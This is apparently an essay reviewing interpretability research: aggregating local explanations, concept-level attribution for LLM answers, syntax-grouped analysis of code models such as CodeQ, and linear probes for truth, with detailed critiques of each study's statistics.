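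In the best-known experiment, which used images, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the same photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

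These experiments show that people can use LIME to find a model's flaws, but not that the importance scores I_j describe the model as a whole, because they compared submodular pick only with random selection.

### The rule decides which word comes first

Most global methods reduce all of a word's scores to one number instead of showing examples. Suppose ten reviews all contain "cheap", which has a score of +0.6 in the five that praise the price and -0.6 in the five that complain about quality. "Great" has a score of +0.3 in all ten, and "superb" appears once, with a score of +0.9.

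| Rule | cheap | great | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all ten reviews | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute value over all ten reviews | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute value where the word occurs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| LIME's square root of the sum | 2.45 | 1.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of reviews where the word has the largest absolute weight | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each of the three words comes first under at least one rule. The mean weight of "cheap" is 0, the same as for a word the classifier ignores, because its positive and negative weights cancel. Its mean absolute weight of 0.6 shows that the word matters, but it would also be 0.6 if "cheap" always made a review look positive. Reporting both means distinguishes these cases, and so does counting how many weights are positive and how many are negative. Tests with concept activation vectors also count signs to summarize derivatives.

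Clustering keeps such differences visible by grouping similar explanations before summarizing them. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) builds a tree with the LIME explanation of each text at the bottom, groups of texts in the middle and a single explanation for the whole dataset at the top. In the example, "cheap" could be good in one middle group and bad in another, but the explanation at the top can give it only one weight. *Open the Black Box* (2018) also merges local explanations step by step, then looks for a collection that imitates the model well without too many rules.

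The choice of texts matters as much as the rule. For the same classifier, the mean for "cheap" is +0.36 if eight of the ten reviews praise the price and -0.36 if only two do. The mean absolute value is 0.6 in both cases, but adding ten reviews without the word would halve it to 0.3. LIME's importance grows with the number of texts, so using four copies of every review would double it from 2.45 to 4.9. Anyone comparing two models this way should therefore use the same texts for both.

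A single average can also mislead people who work with these tools every day. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had a higher mean absolute SHAP score than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43) because a minority of people with very large scores pulled up the average. But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for working hours. The researchers showed seven developers four rankings based on different summary statistics, and the developers became less sure that they understood the model. Several used the differences between the rankings to look for errors in the data, though they worried about the extra time this would take.

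### Do the combined scores reflect the model?

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested LIME's importance score against two alternatives. One is the mean absolute weight over the texts where a word occurs. The other multiplies LIME's importance by a factor between 0 and 1 that is low when a word matters equally for many classes:

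I_j × (1 - (H_j - H_min) / (H_max - H_min))

H_j is the entropy of the word's importance across the classes, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

They trained one neural network to label 3,000 short review sentences as positive or negative, and another to sort about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. For each rule, they removed words from every test document in the order of its global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall steeply within the first few removals.

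Removing words in order of LIME's importance did only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first few removals had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives, the mean and the entropy-weighted rule, did clearly better. The mean was slightly ahead on sentiment, and the entropy-weighted rule was ahead on the 20 topics, where a word such as "orbit" may matter a lot for one class and little for the rest. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute LIME's weak result to its sum, in which the many small weights of a common word such as "the" can add up to a high total.

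This is fairly strong evidence against using LIME's importance as a ranking, but not for any one replacement. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) found nearly the opposite order using Anchor, a method that marks a word as important if randomly changing the rest of the text usually leaves the prediction the same. Ranking words by the share of their occurrences that Anchor marked, which corresponds to the mean, worked worst. Ranking them by the square root of the count did about as well as the paper's own new rule.

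The studies probably disagree partly because they measured success differently. The 2019 study removed words from every document, whereas Mor and colleagues removed only the top 20 words for the whole collection and left documents without them unchanged. Rare words can hardly score well on the second test, and the mean tends to rank them highly. For spam reviews of home goods, the mean put "castle", "boys" and "wars" near the top, while the top words by the square root included "great" and "love" along with "and" and "my".

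They also tested individual words from their own rule by adding them to new texts. "Small" was a top word for genuine toy reviews. Appending "It is just a small item" to spam reviews cut the classifier's accuracy by 60 per cent, while the same sentence with "usual" instead of "small" cut it by only 8 per cent. This test is more convincing than a ranking because it checks whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on texts that were not used to produce it.

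### When the output is a whole text

A language model is in effect a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so LIME and Shapley values can explain a single next token. But a longer answer needs a separate explanation for each of its tokens. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens. A six-token answer then produces 8 × 6 = 48 scores, and computing the Shapley values for one output token takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model.

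The 48 scores also concern exact wording, which is often not what people want to know about. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, object that token-level methods miss paraphrases, often highlight words such as "the", and break up the context that gives words their meaning. Deleting words can leave a garbled prompt, and the model's response to it may tell us little about the original prompt. For classifiers, *LIME-LLM* (2026) addresses this problem by using a language model to fill the gaps with fluent substitutes.

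A researcher can score each input word by measuring how much the meaning of the whole answer changes when words are removed. Naudot and colleagues do this with Shapley values, using the similarity between the answers to the shortened and full prompts as the payoff. But a model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same shortened prompt. The Shapley scores sum to the right total only because each subset's payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these no longer cancel if the model generates a new answer each time. Storing one answer per subset restores the total, although another run could still produce different scores. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) questions whether Shapley values have a sound theoretical basis for open-ended text.

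Amara and colleagues call their own method ConceptX. Its concepts are the content words of the prompt, such as nouns and verbs, that have entries in ConceptNet, a large database of related terms. The software chooses random subsets S of these concepts. It deletes the remaining concepts, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and has the model answer each altered prompt. It then compares each answer f(S) with a target text t:

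v(S) = cos(Emb(f(S)), Emb(t))

Emb is a small model that turns a text into a vector, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. A concept's score is the average similarity with the concept in the prompt minus the average without it. The target is usually the model's original answer, but it can be a word such as "harmful", in which case the score measures how much each concept pushes the answer in that direction.

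In one test, the researchers had ChatGPT write neutral instructions such as "Describe an ideal CEO" and added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to make 240 prompts. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases, while TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in under a tenth. The comparison favors ConceptX because ConceptX ranks only content words. The CEO prompt has about four, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two about half the time.

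Two further tests deleted the top-ranked word. In film reviews, the researchers measured how far this changed the probability of the original sentiment. In 1,113 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from Mistral-7B, they measured how often the attack still worked. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* reports these results:

| How the word was chosen | Sentiment change, Gemma-3-4B | Sentiment change, Mistral-7B | Successful attacks |
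|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX with deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 | 24.2% |
| ConceptX with neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 | 28.1% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 23.3% |

Without any deletion, 46.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded. ConceptX beat TokenSHAP on the attacks and on the sentiment test with Mistral, but lost on the sentiment test with Gemma. Amara and colleagues attribute this loss to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not", which ConceptX ignores. Asking GPT-4o mini for the most important word worked best in every column, but that doesn't make its choices more faithful. A separate classifier scored the edited film reviews, so a method can do well on the sentiment test by choosing words that matter to sentiment in general, whether or not they mattered to Gemma or Mistral. The attack test uses Mistral's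 own answers, but deleting the word "drug" from a question about drugs may just make the question harmless.

More recent methods try to run the original model fewer times. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses an open model as a stand-in, which also provides probabilities that a commercial model may not reveal. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats sentences as concepts and trains a separate model to identify which sentences of the prompt match chosen sentences of the answer. Once trained, the separate model can do this without calling the original. In both cases, the quality of the explanation depends on how closely the stand-in imitates the original model.

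ConceptX still explains one prompt at a time. Amara and colleagues leave for future work the question of which concepts consistently lead to unsafe or biased answers across many prompts.

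## Models of code: grouping token probabilities by syntax

Finding which concepts matter consistently across many prompts is easier in code than in ordinary prose, because a parser can assign each token to a concept. Doing this for prose requires a hand-made list, a database of related terms or a second model.

### A parser supplies the concepts

A parser applies the grammar of a programming language to a piece of code and returns a syntax tree. Take this line of Python:

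if x > 0: return x

A parser turns the line `if x > 0: return x` into a tree. The whole line is an if statement. It contains the keyword "if", a comparison ("x", ">" and "0"), a colon, and a return statement ("return" and "x"). These pieces of text are the leaves of the tree, and the inner nodes group them. Anyone who runs the same parser on this line gets the same tree, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

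Researchers still have to decide how to group the tokens. The last "x" is an identifier (a name the programmer chose), but it is also part of a return statement and an if statement, so they have to decide what to count it as. A grammar also has too many node types for a reader to take in, so researchers sort them into broader categories such as "decisions" or "iteration". A parser treats a whole comment as one unit, so Khati and colleagues' method uses a separate natural-language toolkit to sort the English words in a prompt into nouns, verbs and so on.

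### How well models predict each kind of syntax

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, present a method called ASTxplainer, named after the abstract syntax tree. It runs a model over human-written code and records the probability that the model gave to the actual next token at each position. It then matches tokens with tree nodes by their position in the text. If the tokenizer splits the name "string" into "str" and "ing", both go to the same identifier node. The node for a function's parameter list gets the brackets and every token between them.

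Each node's score combines the probabilities of the tokens under it. In one example, the five parts of a parameter list have scores of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the list gets their mean, 0.23. The experiments used the median instead, which would be 0.10 for the same list.

Palacio and colleagues tested 12 models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 50,000 Python snippets. All the snippets came from changes that programmers made in 2022 or later, because the models' training data ended before then. These are the scores for six of the models:

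| Model | Parameters | Last trained on | All categories | Iteration | Names and strings | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | mostly English | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | mostly English | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| CodeGen | 2 billion | mostly English | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| codeparrot-small | 110 million | Python | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
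| CodeGen | 350 million | Python | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| CodeGen | 2 billion | Python | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Training on code made a large difference. After training on Python, the CodeGen model with 350 million parameters scored higher than a GPT-Neo model almost eight times its size. But the smallest GPT-Neo, though clearly worse than codeparrot-small overall, beat it on loops. Palacio and colleagues suggest that this is because "for" and "while" are also English words with similar meanings.

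They treat a score of 0.6 as acceptable and call categories below 0.5 erroneous. This is too strict for names and strings. Only a few tokens, such as a closing bracket, make sense after "print(x", but a programmer can call a new variable almost anything. A low score for names may just mean that names are hard to guess. It is safer to compare two models on the same category than two categories in the same model.

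Palacio and colleagues also estimated how the category scores affect a model's loss, which is the average of -log p over the tokens of a snippet. Identifiers had the largest effect, at -1.78 for the weakest model and -2.89 for the strongest. But the scores and the loss come from the same token probabilities. If the probabilities of identifiers rise and the rest stay the same, the loss falls by definition, and it falls more when a snippet has more identifiers.

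In a user study with 40 responses, 57 per cent of those who saw a simplified tree found it easy to read and 43 per cent found it useful. Of those who saw a plain row of tokens with their probabilities, 29 per cent found it easy to read and 57 per cent found it useful. The percentages are consistent with groups of six or seven people, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

ASTrust, a 2024 method from the same research group, also averages token probabilities over tree nodes. Bodla and Yang (2025), in *PROTOCODE*, object that it needs too much memory when a model samples its tokens, because it has to store the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step. That seems avoidable, since the software needs the full distribution only to compute the chosen token's probability and can then discard the rest. ASTxplainer, for example, kept only one number per token.

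### Separating causes from correlations

A model may score worse on one collection of code than on another because the collections differ in some way the researcher didn't intend to test. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on every short function and 3 on every long one, with or without bugs. If 80 per cent of the buggy functions are long and only 20 per cent of the fixed ones are, the average loss is 2.6 on buggy code and 1.4 on fixed code. The whole gap comes from length, but a researcher who compared only the averages could attribute it to bugs.

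Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, address this problem with a method called do_code. The researcher first draws a graph of what might cause what. Here, length (Z) might affect both whether a function has a bug (T) and the model's loss (Y), which makes it a confounder. The adjustment formula then estimates what would happen if someone set T directly:

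p(Y | do(T = t)) = sum over z of p(Y | T = t, Z = z) × p(Z = z)

The formula gives buggy and fixed code the same mix of lengths. If half of all functions are long, the adjusted loss in the example is 2 for both.

Something similar happened with real data and a small GPT-2 model. The distributions of loss on buggy and fixed code differed by a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.67, but after adjustment for length, the estimated effect of a bug on average loss was about -0.0002. The distance compares the shapes of two distributions, so the two numbers are on different scales and don't show how much of the association disappeared. Still, the estimated effect is close to zero, and loss was strongly correlated with length (0.87 for buggy code and 0.86 for fixed code). The number of layers in a model also showed a strong correlation and an effect near zero.

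do_code has a clustering function that assigns each token to a syntactic category, so researchers can describe such effects in programmers' terms. For example, they can check whether a change in the code affects operators more than brackets. Java has ten categories, based on keywords, and Python has eleven, based on the grammar. Palacio and colleagues found that tokens marking blocks of code, such as brackets and semicolons, showed less confounding than other categories in all the models they tested except one similar to BERT.

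The method includes several checks, such as replacing T with random values, which should bring the effect to zero. But the answer still depends on the graph, because the formula can't adjust for a confounder that the researcher left out.

ASTxplainer and do_code both describe how well a model predicts different kinds of code. Neither identifies the parts of a prompt that led the model to predict a particular token.

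### The smallest context that gives the same prediction

One way to find those parts is to remove as much of the context as possible without changing the prediction. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the best rationale for a token y_t as the smallest set S of earlier tokens that still makes y_t the most likely next token:

minimize |S| subject to argmax over y of p(y | tokens in S) = y_t

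The number of possible sets doubles with each token of context, and the problem is NP-hard. They therefore use a greedy algorithm, which adds one token at a time and always picks the one that raises the probability of y_t the most:

S_(n+1) = S_n ∪ {k}, where k maximizes p(y_t | tokens in S_n ∪ {k})

The algorithm stops once y_t is the most likely next token. It always stops, because in the worst case S contains the whole context.

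Their example explains why a model predicts "bark" at the end of a sentence about loud and hungry dogs. The set already contains "dogs", and the software tries adding each remaining word:

| Word added to "dogs" | Resulting probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| loud | 0.41 |
| hungry | 0.13 |
| The | 0.04 |
| and | 0.03 |

The search then adds "loud". If "bark" is now the most likely word, the rationale is "loud" and "dogs". Otherwise, the search continues. In practice, the software always starts with the token just before the prediction, because a transformer predicts each token from the vector at the previous position.

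One difficulty with this procedure is that language models are trained on complete contexts and may behave strangely on a few scattered words. When GPT-2's only input is the word "the", placed somewhere other than at the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again.

Vafa and colleagues deal with this by training the model further on incomplete contexts. Half the time they give the model the full context, and the rest of the time a random subset of anywhere from one token to the full length. For the large version of GPT-2, this took 15 hours on a single GPU. The model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text.

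They tested the algorithm on prompts such as one that mentions landing in Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and then asks for the capital. The greedy rationales had 7.1 tokens on average, compared with 14.5 for the best of six methods based on gradients or attention. On 40 examples where an exhaustive search was possible, they were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible rationale. Every greedy rationale contained the word that determined the answer, such as "Japan". Only 43 per cent contained no word from the irrelevant sentence, although none of the other methods exceeded 13 per cent.

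A rationale is also only one set of tokens that would have been enough for the model to make its prediction. If a prompt mentions both France and the Eiffel Tower, either may be enough to predict "Paris". The algorithm stops after finding one, although the model may have used both when given the full prompt.

### CodeQ: from tokens to categories

Khati and colleagues use these rationales in CodeQ, their method for models that write code. Take a short piece of Python with five tokens, "if", "x", ":", "return" and "x", and suppose that the greedy algorithm finds these rationales:

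| Predicted token | Rationale |
|---|---|
| x (first) | if |
| : | if, x |
| return | if, : |
| x (second) | x, return |

CodeQ stores the rationales in a matrix with one row and one column per token. The entry φ_ij is 1 if token i belongs to the rationale for token j, and 0 otherwise. Here the matrix is five by five and contains seven ones.

The mapping step replaces each token with its category and combines the entries that now fall in the same place. If we simply add them up, the result for the example is:

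| Source category | conditionals | identifiers | punctuation | return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditionals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| identifiers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| punctuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The columns are the categories of the predicted tokens. The 1 where "identifiers" meets "identifiers" records that one name helped predict another, but no longer which ones or how far apart they were. CodeQ can repeat the mapping to merge the categories into broader groups. However long the snippets are, their category matrices all have the same size, so a reduction step can combine them with a mean, a median or another rule, as in

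Φ = g(φ_C for every snippet and trial)

where φ_C is the category matrix of one snippet in one trial.

Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ mainly to codeparrot-small, the 110-million-parameter model that also appears in the ASTxplainer results. They built four testbeds of 100 prompts each. The first testbed's prompts contain a function's signature (its name and parameters) and part of its body. The second adds a docstring (an English description of the function). The third has the signature and docstring but no body, and the fourth has only the docstring. The model completed each prompt 30 times, for a total of 12,000 completions.

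They chose greedy rationales over LIME and Shapley values partly to save computation. By their estimate, a common way of approximating Shapley values takes about 3,048 runs of the model for a 500-token prompt. But finding a seven-token greedy rationale for the same prompt takes almost 3,500 runs, because the software tries nearly every remaining token at each step. It may still be faster, since each run processes only a few tokens.

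Khati and colleagues also say that greedy rationales are faithful by design because they preserve the model's prediction. That holds for the model after further training on incomplete contexts, not for the original model. Vafa and colleagues found that, on the same kind of prompt, the average greedy rationale for GPT-2 had 13.1 tokens before the extra training and 7.1 after it, although the model predicted ordinary text about equally well. An explanation of the retrained model may therefore be wrong for the original.

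The context sizes used in training also matter. Vafa and colleagues calculated that if they chose random subsets of GPT-2's 1,024-token context, 99 per cent would contain between 464 and 560 tokens and practically none would contain fewer than ten, so they varied the size. Khati and colleagues report a dropout rate of 0.5. If this means that each token had an even chance of being removed, codeparrot-small was rarely trained on the tiny contexts with which the greedy algorithm begins.

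### What the category scores show

CodeQ also assigns a probability to each token in a rationale, apparently the predicted token's probability when that rationale token was added. The medians were usually below 0.012 for individual tokens and about 0.06 to 0.07 for most programming categories. Khati and colleagues conclude that each token has little influence, but that a category's tokens together have substantial influence.

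A median can't show this, because it doesn't add probabilities together. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.01, the group's median is still 0.01. The two sets of medians also can't come from the same numbers. The paper describes a category's score as the median of all its token probabilities. On the first testbed, 29 of the 30 categories had a median above 0.02, and the other, grammatical particles, appeared only about three times per trial. At least half of the probabilities in each of the 29 categories were therefore above 0.02, so the median across all tokens must be too. One possible reason the token-level figure is lower is that those medians were calculated separately for each pair of source and target, including many pairs that rarely occur.

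The next result concerns how often each category appears in rationales. These are some of the figures for the first testbed:

| Category | Mean appearances per trial | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| expression | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| loops | 261 | 0.092 |
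| exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax far more than on the logic of a program. In their text, "structural" is the most common category, with about 1.19 million appearances, but in their table "errors" comes first and "structural" fourth. The text may cover all four testbeds, but they do not explain the difference. "Errors", the most common category in the table, are probably pieces of code that the parser could not fit into a tree, as might be expected when a prompt breaks off in the middle of a function. Khati and colleagues also list "structural" and "statements" under "semantic" in the table, although they cite both in the text as evidence of shallow syntax.

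A more serious problem is that the counts are not adjusted for how common each category is in the prompts. Most functions contain dozens of punctuation marks and at most a few loops. Suppose 20 per cent of the tokens in the prompts are punctuation and 0.1 per cent are loop keywords. An algorithm that chose tokens at random would then pick punctuation 200 times as often. The ratio in the table is about 140, so with these invented shares, loops would appear in rationales more often, relative to punctuation, than chance predicts. To show a preference for punctuation, a researcher would have to divide each category's share of the rationales by its share of the prompts. If anything, the median probabilities in the table are evidence of the opposite preference, since they are higher for loops, conditionals and exceptions than for the common categories.

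The algorithm may add to this problem. Khati and colleagues say it starts from an empty set, but they also say they did not modify it, and the original software always starts with the token just before the prediction. If CodeQ does the same, it counts that token for every prediction, even when the token mattered little, and the token will usually belong to a common category.

Khati and colleagues also report that some categories depend mainly on themselves. This holds for assertions, statements that check whether a condition is true. On all four testbeds, the strongest link to assertions among the ten categories they list comes from other assertions (0.26 to 0.41). It does not hold for loops, which they give as an example. The link from loops to loops ranges from 0.03 to 0.08, and on every testbed at least one other category has a stronger link to loops.

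Some of the largest values rest on very little data. Exceptions have a link of 0.647 to punctuation on the first testbed, but they appeared in rationales only 43 times per trial on average, and 16 times in a typical trial. The 30 trials don't help much because they all use the same 100 prompts, so they show how much the results vary when the model samples again but not when the prompts change.

### The fall in entropy

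Khati and colleagues ask whether their patterns could have arisen from noise, and they answer with entropy. They compare how widely the rationales are spread over tokens and over categories:

| Testbed | Tokens, bits | Categories, bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and part of body | 18.18 | 9.74 | -46.4% |
| Docstring, signature and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | -52.2% |
| Docstring and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | -52.2% |
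| Docstring only | 19.82 | 9.93 | -49.9% |

They describe this as a fall of more than 50 per cent, which is true of two of the four testbeds. They think it shows that the categories capture genuine patterns in the model's reasoning.

The fall in entropy can't show that, because any grouping lowers entropy or leaves it unchanged, as the "Paris" and "Rome" example illustrated. Khati and colleagues did not compare their categories with random ones. Entropy depends only on how much probability falls into each group, so 30 random groups with the same totals would have lowered it by exactly the same amount. A useful comparison would need a different measure, such as how well the links between categories in half of the prompts predict the links in the other half.

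The reported entropy values are also impossible for 30 categories. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common, so the maximum for 30 categories is log2(30), or 4.9 bits. For the first testbed, the reported value is 9.74 bits, but the appearances in the category table give about 3.0.

Counting pairs of source and target categories would not explain the four values. There are 900 possible pairs, so the maximum entropy would be 9.81 bits, and three of the values are higher than that. The fourth does not fit either, because the entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the entropies of its two parts, which is 3.0 + 4.9 = 7.9 bits on the first testbed.

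The token values are just as hard to explain. An entropy of 20.89 bits requires at least 1.9 million different items, but GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. The calculation must have counted something other than types of token and types of category, but the paper does not make clear what, so the percentages in the table have no clear meaning.

### Generating tests in Java

Khati and colleagues also applied CodeQ to BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model they had trained to write a test for a Java method, given the method and parts of the surrounding class. They used 1,000 examples and again ran 30 trials.

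The method under test had the highest average score, at 0.5, ahead of method signatures at 0.22 and the class name at 0.14. A programmer would expect this, so the result is reassuring but not a demanding test of CodeQ. The class's fields, which hold its data, had an average score of only 0.006 but contributed about 11,000 tokens to the rationales. Ranking by count and by average score would therefore give quite different impressions of how much the fields matter.

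The average length of the generated tests fell from 83 tokens to about 47 by the thirtieth trial. There would be no reason for this drop if the trials were independent repeats, so it is doubtful whether they can be treated as 30 measurements of the same thing.

### Comparing rationales with people's choices

Khati and colleagues invited 86 people to their user study and received 37 usable responses, from 15 researchers and 22 students. The participants looked at ten outputs, five in Python and five in Java, and marked the prompt tokens they thought were responsible for each output. The researchers compared the marked tokens with CodeQ's rationales using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. If a person marks three tokens, the rationale has seven, and one token is in both, the similarity is 1/9, or 0.11.

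The average similarity was 0.074 for Python and 0.306 for Java. Khati and colleagues see this as a substantial gap between the model's reasoning and that of human developers. The paper does not report how much the participants agreed with each other, which makes the figures hard to judge. The size of a rationale also limits its similarity score, so a 13-token rationale that includes all three of a person's choices scores only 3/13, or 0.23.

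Vafa and colleagues provide a rough comparison for English. They had one person rank the words of a passage by how useful they were for guessing its last word, then revealed the words in that order to a second person until that person guessed correctly. Over 107 passages, greedy rationales had an average similarity of 0.25 with the revealed words. So 0.306 is slightly higher than the English result, and only the Python result looks unusually low.

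Eight of the ten outputs contained errors, so participants were mostly trying to explain mistakes that they might never have made themselves. Low similarity shows that the rationales did not match people's expectations, which makes them less plausible. They might still be faithful, or they might reflect quirks of the greedy algorithm.

Still, 89 per cent of participants thought CodeQ would be useful for fine-tuning a model and 84 per cent for interpreting its output, though only 56 per cent for debugging. Between 78 and 79 per cent found the explanations informative, but only 52 to 59 per cent found the diagrams easy to read. When shown the actual rationales, 53.6 per cent agreed with those for Python and 62 per cent with those for Java.

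No participant saw explanations from another method, so the study can't show that people would prefer CodeQ to LIME or to a plain list of tokens. Khati and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study exploratory. They add that several participants found token-level explanations too fine-grained. They did not test whether CodeQ helps people complete tasks, and they advise caution about claiming that it would be useful in everyday programming.

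They accept that a different set of categories could change the results, but argue that people need some abstraction to understand the explanations. They used small models because the method requires further training and many runs. They present these models as demonstrations of the method, which they say should work on other transformers. Small models are reasonable for introducing a method, but they don't support the paper's broader statements about how language models reason about code, which rest mostly on one model with 110 million parameters.

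### Protocode: examples as explanations

Bodla and Yang object that CodeQ takes too much computation because it samples each output repeatedly. They propose Protocode to study how solved examples in the prompt affect the generated code. They train a small network on the hidden states of 75,000 programming problems with solutions, and use it to pick one typical example, or prototype, for each of nine programming languages. They put these prototypes in the prompt before each new problem.

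On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the examples slightly improved the results of all six models. CodeLlama-7B, for instance, solved 12.2 per cent of the problems at least once in ten attempts, up from 11.6 per cent. However, better results don't show that the explanations, which come from a separate calculation, are correct.

Protocode adds up the vectors of the prototypes to get a single vector z_a. It then gives each generated token i, with vector z_i, a score based on this gradient:

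d(z_a · z_i) / dz_i

The score is supposed to measure how strongly the examples influenced that token. Protocode averages the scores over the syntax tree and over eight categories, much as ASTrust does with probabilities. But the derivative of z_a · z_i with respect to z_i is z_a, which is the same for every token, so the formula, taken literally, would give loops, operators and everything else in a snippet the same score.

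Bodla and Yang report scores that differ between categories, so their software presumably calculates something else. They suggest that the models may be bad at generating error handling, because it had the lowest score for all six. But even if the scores measured what they are meant to, a low score would mean only that the examples had little influence on the error handling, which a model might write well without them.

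## Testing for a concept chosen in advance: probes and concept activation vectors

To test whether a model's hidden states differ between true and false statements, or between texts about France and texts about Spain, researchers choose a concept, collect texts with and without it, and compare the hidden states. Token probabilities and rationales don't establish whether such a difference exists.

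### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns the probability that the text has concept c:

p(c|h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))

Here w is a vector of the same length as the hidden state, and b is a single number. The researcher runs the language model on labelled texts and saves one hidden state for each, always from the same layer and usually from the last token. Without changing the language model, the researcher then fits w and b so that texts with the concept get high probabilities and the others get low ones.

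Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the fit gave w = (2, -1) and b = 0. A text with h = (1.5, 1) scores 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. A text with h = (0, 1) scores -1, which gives a probability of 0.27. The vector w is the probe's candidate for the direction that represents the concept.

Researchers then test the probe on held-out texts, which were not used to fit it, because its accuracy on the training texts is uninformative. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and if there are at least as many numbers as training texts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random.

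### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes to study whether LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent the truth of simple statements. They wrote most of the statements from templates, covering the locations of cities ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. Some variants add "not", and others join two statements with "and" or "or". They also used three less tidy collections from earlier work, one with 31,960 claims, as harder tests.

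The template statements are deliberately easy, so a probe would rarely fail because the model didn't know the facts. Marks and Tegmark also tried to remove shortcuts. For example, they picked the countries for false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise a probe could have done well by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

To decide which hidden states to probe, they asked the model whether Chicago is in Canada and replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto. Three groups of replacements moved the answer towards "TRUE", located at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. They used the group at the end of the statement for their probes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this meant probing the state at the full stop after layer 15.

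The best evidence for a general representation of truth comes from transfer between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger" and "smaller") correctly labelled more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. The two sets have almost no words in common, so the probes can't have relied on vocabulary. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model.

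Training on statements together with their opposites helped, because the probe can't then use associations between words as a shortcut for truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, for example, but they appear together both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

A probe might also use the probability of a text as a shortcut. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and probability in the largest model is 0.85, but it falls to -0.63 when the statements contain "not". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on text with no factual claims, in which the last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets where the correlation is negative, so the truth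 probes must have picked up something besides probability.

### New kinds of text and larger models

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text might separate true from false statements. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false, then recognising a false statement helps to predict what follows. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data first memorised individual facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false. The data were built to make this possible, so the experiment shows one way that a truth direction could arise.

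Later work has found limits to how well such directions generalize. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a probe trained on city statements was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it almost always scored the false statement higher. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would therefore conclude that the model has no general truth direction. Probing only a later layer, such as 25, might miss how the direction develops.

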